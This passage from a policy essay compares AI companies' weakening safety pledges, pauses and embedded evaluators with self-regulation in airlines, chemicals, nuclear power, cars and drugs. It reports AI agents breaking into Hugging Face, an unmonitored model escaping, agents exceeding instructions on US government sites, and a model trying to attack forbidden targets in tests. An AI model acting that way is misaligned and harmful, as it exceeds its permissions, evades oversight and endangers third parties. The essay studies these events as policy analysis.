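Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has separate parts for what the whole industry should do, Anthropic's own safety plans, and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By the end of May, it had revised the policy three more times.

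According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

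This argument resembles the earlier example in which a safeguard raises the overall risk by making a careful developer lose too much of its lead. The argument is weaker if one company's restraint would persuade others to slow down. Every leading developer can also make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Critics thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now considered developers' safety commitments worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change, replies that the policy had always said Anthropic might give up key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But it concedes that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding. Anthropic's reputation probably benefited from people believing it had made a stronger promise than the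 one it had written.

Along with competition and regulation, the expected cost of a promise to pause had changed since 2023. Such a promise costs little while the danger is far off. If a pause would cost a developer $1 billion and there is a 5% chance it will need one, the promise has an expected cost of $50 million. If the company grows until a pause would cost $10 billion, and the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost is $5 billion. That increase alone could lead a company to abandon the promise, even if the threat of a law stayed the same.

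### The same retreat at other companies

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its first framework, also from 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk.

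Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the institute's 2026 index found that all four companies had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Several reviewers are prominent advocates of stronger action against AI risk, so they may have judged the changes harshly, but the companies' own texts support the basic finding.

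These changes fit the theory of self-regulation because they came after federal regulation had become less likely. Competition could also explain them, and the companies cited it as a reason. SB 53 may have contributed to Anthropic's change, since the law had taken effect in January, before Anthropic changed its policy, and had made strict promises legally riskier. The timing alone doesn't show how much each factor mattered.

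### Did OpenAI's framework make it pause?

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

In August 2026 the framework did lead OpenAI to pause some work, but an accident was at least as important a cause. The order of events below comes from OpenAI's own announcements.

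- **July:** After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused some training for two weeks.
- **7 August:** OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out Critical abilities in its next model, Astra. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.
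- **18 August:** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause and said that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. It gave both the break-in and the Astra results as reasons.
- **28 August:** OpenAI restarted the large run.
- **1 September:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level, but that its safeguards were good enough for release.

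*Path to Astra* places the two-week pause after the break-in, which didn't involve Astra. The clearest effect of the framework was therefore the partial halt on 7 August.

Along with the pauses, OpenAI did a lot of safety engineering. It isolated risky work from the internet and began checking the internal activity of its most capable models at every step when they trained with tools. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In tests that tempted models to attack forbidden targets, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But Astra looked less safe in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, so OpenAI's own tests don't settle how safe it was.

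Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI is now rewriting its safety framework, and the new version could be stricter, or it could relax the rules just as they have begun to restrict the company.

Some people doubted OpenAI's motives for pausing frontier model training. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, notes that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion disappointed investors, while Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion. Some internet users called the pause marketing, or suspected that companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the pause was really about safety, because OpenAI itself decided when the danger was critical, which safeguards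 were enough and when to resume.

Anthropic did not follow with its own pause. It said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The September call for a slowdown

Staff at AI companies had been asking for a slower pace since the summer. In July, 1,134 of them signed a letter asking the US government to develop the means to control the speed of AI development (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of the danger to humanity, and within days the heads of several companies were calling for a slowdown (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

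The most detailed plan came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had chosen. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

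Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei stressed that "pacing" didn't mean halting training, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment research.

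OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and said his company would admit evaluators too. Garekar reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the call, while xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

The supporters disagreed about how much they could do without the government. Amodei wanted a waiver from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Altman welcomed federal standards but said that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or a waiver. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He added that their motives weren't purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability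 exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack.

Trump rejected the slowdown on 13 September. He conceded that "we can put guardrails" but said that "whoever wins with AI wins", and the next day he called the companies' concerns a hoax. Later that month he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, though he repeated that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

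On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Four days later Trump hosted technology executives at the White House to sign a voluntary safety pact, which he described as "almost a constitution". KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found investors and founders in San Francisco delighted that the White House preferred self-policing to regulation. Under the theory, a promise has no law to prevent if the president already opposes regulation. But Congress could change hands in November, so the companies had some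 reason to show they could police themselves.

By early December the main result was greater access for evaluators. Congress hadn't passed a law, and developers had no binding limit on their speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI systems improving themselves, and slower development. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

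A promise to go slower is also hard to check. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody outside OpenAI knows how fast the company could otherwise have gone, so a developer that didn't slow down could claim to have kept such a promise.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could make some safety promises easier to check. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

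| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can examine | Much of what employees can | What each agreement covers |
| What they can publish | METR's own reports, which Anthropic can't veto; other evaluators have more limited rights | Their own findings |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

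A published report might leave out a skipped test or a monitor that nobody switched on, but someone inside the company can notice these things. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and an evaluator could have asked about that beforehand. Redactions could weaken this check if a company removed the evidence behind an unwelcome finding. Delays also weaken it, because a warning published after a model's release does little to help people decide whether to rely on the model.

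The comparison with banks also has limits. A bank examiner works for a government that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report what it finds. METR's access, like the UK institute's, depends on the companies' goodwill.

METR works inside both companies, which could help them slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies find restraint easier when they can quickly see what their competitors are doing. A trusted evaluator could confirm that both had slowed down without revealing either's research to the other. Both companies would have to let METR examine the speed of their research as well as the safety of their models.

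### Competition, fear of regulation, staff or conviction?

Competition explains the weakened pledges well, since the companies gave it as a reason and wrote it into their frameworks. It explains OpenAI's pauses less well, because OpenAI stopped some training while its competitors continued. The pauses may not have hurt the company much, though. Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

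Fear of regulation could explain the commitments of 2023 and perhaps the voluntary pact of 2026. It is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic, which gave $40 million to a political network that backs binding rules. A company that made promises only to prevent a law would be unlikely to spend money electing people who wanted one, although it might do so to influence the law's content. The explanation fits OpenAI somewhat better, because although the company endorsed federal standards, its president helped fund a super PAC that wanted light regulation.

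Staff have influence because they are hard to replace. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers no figures, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves the whole industry. A resignation and a letter with more than a thousand signatures did come before the September statements, but so did the Hugging Face break-in, which could have alarmed both staff and executives.

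Conviction is the hardest motive to test, because executives can say they care about safety whether or not they do. Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence. In the same week that it dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic refused to remove its limits on military use and lost its Pentagon contract, so it wasn't simply giving up every principle that cost it money. OpenAI said it would put off selling shares to the public this year while it continued its safety work, but disappointing revenue could also have been a reason to wait.

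The explanations do make different predictions:

| Explanation | What a company would do if this were the main reason |
|---|---|
| Competition | Restore its pause pledge once its competitors were bound by similar ones, even with no new law in prospect |
| Fear of regulation | Promise more as a law became likelier, and less after the bill failed |
| Staff pressure | Promise more after resignations or lost recruits, and less when staff became easier to replace |
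| Conviction | Keep an expensive promise when no outsider could see it and no competitor had matched it |

A lawsuit or an investigation might reveal internal records of why a company changed its safety framework, and researchers could learn more from those records. Evaluators embedded in a company could also compare how it behaves where outsiders can and can't see it.

A strong federal law in 2027 would be another test. If companies weakened their pledges mainly because of competition, a law that bound every developer should make them more willing to promise precautions beyond what it required. If they made the pledges mainly to prevent a law, they would have less reason to keep the ones that went beyond it.

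## What made older industries safer?

Airlines, chemical makers, nuclear plants, carmakers and drug companies have faced pressure from customers, courts and voters for decades. We can use their long records of crashes, leaks and deaths to study how companies respond to that pressure, without waiting for a federal AI law.

### Do plane crashes cost airlines money?

If market incentives work anywhere, they should work for airlines. A crash makes headlines, so passengers learn which airline was involved and can book with another. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, but an airline can't insure against losing customers.

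Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after crashes with the demand they would have expected without them. Before the United States let airlines set their own fares and routes in 1978, crashes had little or no effect on demand. They found weak evidence that later crashes reduced it. The airlines' share values fell by a statistically significant amount after crashes, but the loss was "quite small" compared with the accident's total cost to society.

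Estimates of the average fall in an airline's share price within a day of a crash range from about 1.5% to 2.8%. For an airline worth $10 billion, that is $150 million to $280 million. If the crash killed 100 people, and each life is valued at the $10 million that US agencies assume, the deaths alone cost $1 billion. The owners' loss would equal 15 to 28% of that, more than the tenth that the AI developer bore in the earlier example but still far from all of it.

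Mitchell and Maloney found stronger market discipline in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), because they separated crashes by cause. An airline's share price fell when its own mistakes had caused a crash, but hardly moved when the airline was not to blame. This gives companies a good reason to be careful, but investors can only make the distinction if someone establishes the cause, which in the United States is the job of a government agency that investigates every airline crash.

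Passengers seem to forget crashes quickly. Barnett and Lofaso's *After the Crash* (1983) found no detectable reluctance to fly on the DC-10 less than a year after one crashed in Chicago. Zotova's *Post-crash airline pricing* (2017) found that Alaska Airlines had to cut its fares relative to its competitors' after its Flight 261 crashed, but only for a few months. Malaysia Airlines is the main counter-example. Corbet (2020) found that its share price and passenger numbers fell sharply after it suffered two disasters in 2014. Two disasters so close together are very rare, so this case is weak evidence of how passengers respond to an ordinary crash.

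A crash can also hurt airlines that were not involved. In January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an army helicopter collided in Washington, killing 67 people. American's shares were 2.5% lower the next day and 4.5% lower after four days, according to Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025). The EurAsian Times quotes Delta, a competitor, as seeing "a pretty immediate stall" in corporate travel and bookings, though Delta also blamed the economy. This fits the argument that AI companies share a reputation. It may also help explain the economist Savage's observation that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, since an advertisement about a rival's crashes would remind passengers that planes crash.

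The weak reaction may instead mean that passengers keep flying because they trust regulators to ground dangerous planes. If so, the studies understate how harshly customers would treat a careless airline in an unregulated market. AI customers have less reason to trust regulators, but they also have less information, since many AI failures happen in private and no agency investigates each one.

### Do profitable airlines crash less?

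An airline short of money might put off maintenance or training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this with data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents per flight with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) the year before. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident also reduces profits in the year it happens. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign routes and Alaska's harsh conditions.

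A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which suggests that money mattered and that the link didn't arise only because good managers are good at both profit and safety.

The main weakness of Rose's evidence is that accidents are rare. The average airline had about 1.3 a year, most of them without deaths, and the basic estimate narrowly fails the usual test of statistical significance. The link was also clearest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and she found no clear effect for the largest. She suggests that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines could borrow more easily in a bad year.

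In her figures, profit also mattered much less than industry-wide progress. After she allowed for the other factors, accidents per flight fell by about 7% a year across the industry, so a large rise in profit improved safety about as much as one ordinary year of progress. Over the three decades, this yearly decline removed almost nine-tenths of the risk. Better aircraft, air traffic control and regulation probably all contributed, but her data can't separate their effects because they changed for every airline at once.

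A later study by Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, his university, it found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than their targets. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its goal, an accident became 7% less likely. Airlines close to their targets were less safe, perhaps because a small saving on safety could be enough to meet them. Rose and Madsen disagree about airlines in deep financial trouble, but both found that financial pressure can weaken safety even where a crash would be a public disaster. An AI developer trying to meet a revenue forecast before selling shares would be under similar pressure and would face fewer inspectors.

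### Chemical companies that regulated themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress.

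*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's chemical emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with the amount expected from a plant of that size making similar products.

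Members started out dirtier than other companies and improved no faster, and by some measures more slowly. After 1990, non-members sped up their yearly reductions by about 11 percentage points, while members sped up by only about 2. King and Lenox suspect that some heavy polluters joined because membership made them look like everyone else. They urge caution about the slower improvement, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with its own past. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members.

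In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar non-member plants. Pollution in their sample was falling by 4% a year, so members were between three and four years behind non-members.

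The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, then studied accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* and got the opposite result. They counted 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that the programme prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69%. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 per 100 plants.

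The 69% figure deserves some suspicion. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The larger estimate implies that without the programme they would have had 4.31, almost four times the non-members' rate. That estimate depends on a statistical model of why companies joined, and it is significant only by a lenient test. But even the smaller estimate suggests that the programme reduced accidents.

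If both findings are right, members did more to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, although the programme covered both, probably because preventing accidents was better for them financially. An explosion destroys a company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its liability and insurance costs, and closer attention from managers can prevent some explosions cheaply. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and many of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies gained little by emitting less.

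From 2005 members had to be certified by independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the requirement had no discernible effect on emissions. An earlier version (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) found that emissions were falling at both member and non-member plants, but that members always emitted more. The original codes set no limit on emissions, so a plant could follow all the required procedures and still pollute as much as before.

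The Responsible Care programme is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) counts nearly 1,200 audited plants. Members have cut sulphur emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2%. The number of plants reporting those pollutants rose by 14%, so emissions per reporting plant fell. These are the industry's own figures, with no comparison to non-members.

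AI companies' safety frameworks resemble the chemical industry's codes, because each developer chooses its own thresholds and much of the evidence. Outsiders could check the chemical industry's promises more easily, because the law had required plants since 1987 to report their toxic emissions in pounds. They could therefore discover that the industry's programme wasn't reducing those emissions. AI developers report incidents and publish test results, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous their models are.

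### How nuclear plants came to inspect one another

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 convinced American electricity companies that an accident at one reactor could close all of their reactors. An executive later told Claims Journal (2010), "The industry knows we sink or swim together." The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the year of the accident to inspect one another's plants.

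INPO relies on several kinds of pressure:

- Experienced plant operators inspect each site and look for problems that an outsider might miss.
- Chief executives have to explain poor results to the heads of the other companies.
- Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners must contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a pro-nuclear blog, says this makes the plants one another's insurers. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.
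- INPO can tell the government. King and Lenox report that it has twice passed its findings on a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which ordered one shutdown.

The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), concluded that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", because a company that ignored its peers knew the NRC might step in. But his study is a detailed history and has no comparison group. A document published by the NRC lists 27 INPO members and describes INPO as overseeing the whole industry, so there were no similar plants outside it. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so either INPO or the stricter rules could have made plants safer.

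After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered the same model for offshore drilling. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's view that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. The commission's leaders told the House Natural Resources Committee that self-policing should supplement government enforcement but could not replace it.

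Companies that inspect themselves may still want less government enforcement. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, reports in *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017) that the nuclear industry proposed that year to end the NRC's engineering inspections and submit its own assessments instead. The NRC and the industry still work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

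Frontier AI has some of the same features. There are few developers, a disaster at one could bring down the rest, and their engineers know best where the weaknesses are. But nuclear plants mostly sold electricity in separate areas at prices set by regulators, so a company lost nothing by showing a neighbour how to run a reactor. An AI developer that let OpenAI's engineers inspect its research would be giving secrets to a competitor, which is one reason to use an outside evaluator such as METR. Antitrust law, from which Amodei wants a waiver, also limits the penalties a trade association can impose on its members. The largest difference is that the United States has no federal AI regulator to which METR could report a reckless developer.

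### Nader and the 1966 car safety law

Carmakers long believed that safety didn't sell. They drew this lesson from 1956, when Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards and Chevrolet outsold it. That was poor evidence, since Chevrolet usually outsold Ford anyway.

In 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, in which he accused carmakers of ignoring known ways to protect people in a crash. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. The scandal made Nader famous, and in September 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The early standards required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of spearing the driver.

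In 1966 about 5.5 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. The rate is now below 1.5. But it had already fallen from more than 15 in the 1920s before the law, so the drop since then doesn't by itself show what the standards achieved.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that safety regulations had saved no lives overall. He used the pattern of deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict what would have happened without them, and found that actual deaths were about as high as predicted. He argued that this was because drivers who feel safer take more risks. Suppose new equipment cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, but drivers have 25% more crashes. Just as many drivers die, and they hit 25% more pedestrians. Buyers would have paid for equipment that let them drive faster at the same risk of death.

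Critics replied that his prediction depended heavily on which factors he included. Later evidence is against a full offset. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that wider belt use reduced deaths inside cars, with no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. In 2015 the federal road safety agency estimated that safety features in cars and light trucks had saved about 600,000 lives since 1960. That figure probably overstates the law's effect, because the agency was judging its own work and counted features that carmakers might have added anyway.

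The government also helped the market work by publishing crash-test results, which it has done since the late 1970s. Carmakers now advertise good results, so buyers evidently want safer cars when someone they trust tells them which ones are safe.

AI buyers also have difficulty judging safety for themselves, and Peltzman's argument applies to them too. A company that trusts a more reliable AI agent may give it more power and check it less. But with about 50,000 road deaths a year, researchers could soon see whether a car safety standard worked. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and an AI model, unlike a crash-test dummy, may behave differently when it detects a test.

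### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver spent years investigating the industry, mainly over high prices, but his bill had stalled. Then in July 1962 newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, had caused severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children were affected worldwide. Few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence. Congress passed Kefauver's bill within three months. The new law required companies to prove through controlled studies that a new drug was effective, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it.

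Public anger over thalidomide helped US legislators pass a 1962 drug law that they had drafted for other reasons. The law required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, but thalidomide was an effective sedative, and the earlier law had already kept it off the American market. Voters' anger about electricity bills may similarly help pass a law on frontier AI.

Peltzman also thought the drug law was a mistake. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he reported that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards. He found little sign that ineffective drugs had caused much waste before 1962, since doctors soon stopped prescribing them. He concluded that patients had lost many useful drugs and gained little, at a net cost equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their spending on medicines.

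There are two good replies to Peltzman. First, research became less productive in Britain too, where rules were looser. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that by the late 1960s, the number of new drugs companies got for the same spending had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. So the law may explain only part of the American decline. Second, doctors were worse at spotting useless drugs than Peltzman supposed. When experts reviewed more than 3,000 products that the FDA had cleared before 1962, they found that about a third did not work as claimed.

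Neither reply shows that the delays were harmless. A regulator that approves another thalidomide will face angry parents, but it is less likely to be blamed for delaying a good drug, because people who die waiting for one rarely know that it exists. The MONITOR Act's approval rule for advanced AI models could create the same bias towards caution, and officials would have weaker evidence. A trial with a few thousand patients can measure a drug's common effects, and the pill stays the same after approval. But an AI model may face attackers that no tester anticipated, and its developer may update it every few weeks.

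### Why customers and courts needed the government

The table compares features that helped people outside these companies to demand safety.

| Industry | Can the public see the harm? | Can people tell who caused it? | How many companies? | Is there a capable regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Yes | Usually, after an official investigation | Few large ones | Yes |
| Chemicals | Explosions yes, pollution often not | Explosions yes, pollution often not | More than a thousand | Partly, since many pollutants were unregulated |
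| Nuclear power | Major accidents, yes | Yes | About 26 | Yes, and it can close a plant |
| Cars | Yes, but a bad design may look like bad driving | Only with crash research | Few | Since 1966 |
| Medicines | Often only in trials | Often only in trials | Many | Yes, and it approves drugs before sale |
| Frontier AI | Sometimes | Often, but less so when several companies' agents are involved | Few | Europe has one with strong powers and few staff; the United States has no federal one |

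In all five industries, market incentives worked better when a government supplied something that the market lacked. Investigators told investors which airline was at fault. Crash tests let buyers compare cars. Liability law made explosions expensive for chemical companies, and the NRC gave nuclear executives a reason to listen to one another. The Texas drillers became more careful once they had to carry insurance. Responsible Care's pollution code had the least government backing and has the worst record.

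These cases can't show that markets always need such help. They are famous because something went badly wrong, and historians are less likely to study an industry that became safe to please its customers. Airlines and cars were also getting safer long before some of the rules that people credit for the improvement. Peltzman's work is a useful warning that a popular law can do more harm than its supporters expect, although his strongest claims have not held up well.

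The timing of these measures is less reassuring for AI. The chemical code, the nuclear inspections and the drug law all followed disasters, and the car law came after more than a million Americans had died on the roads. Each industry survived its disasters and learned from them. The Hugging Face break-in was a milder warning for AI companies, but it has not yet led to a federal law. If the next accident is much larger, a law passed in response would come too late to prevent serious harm.
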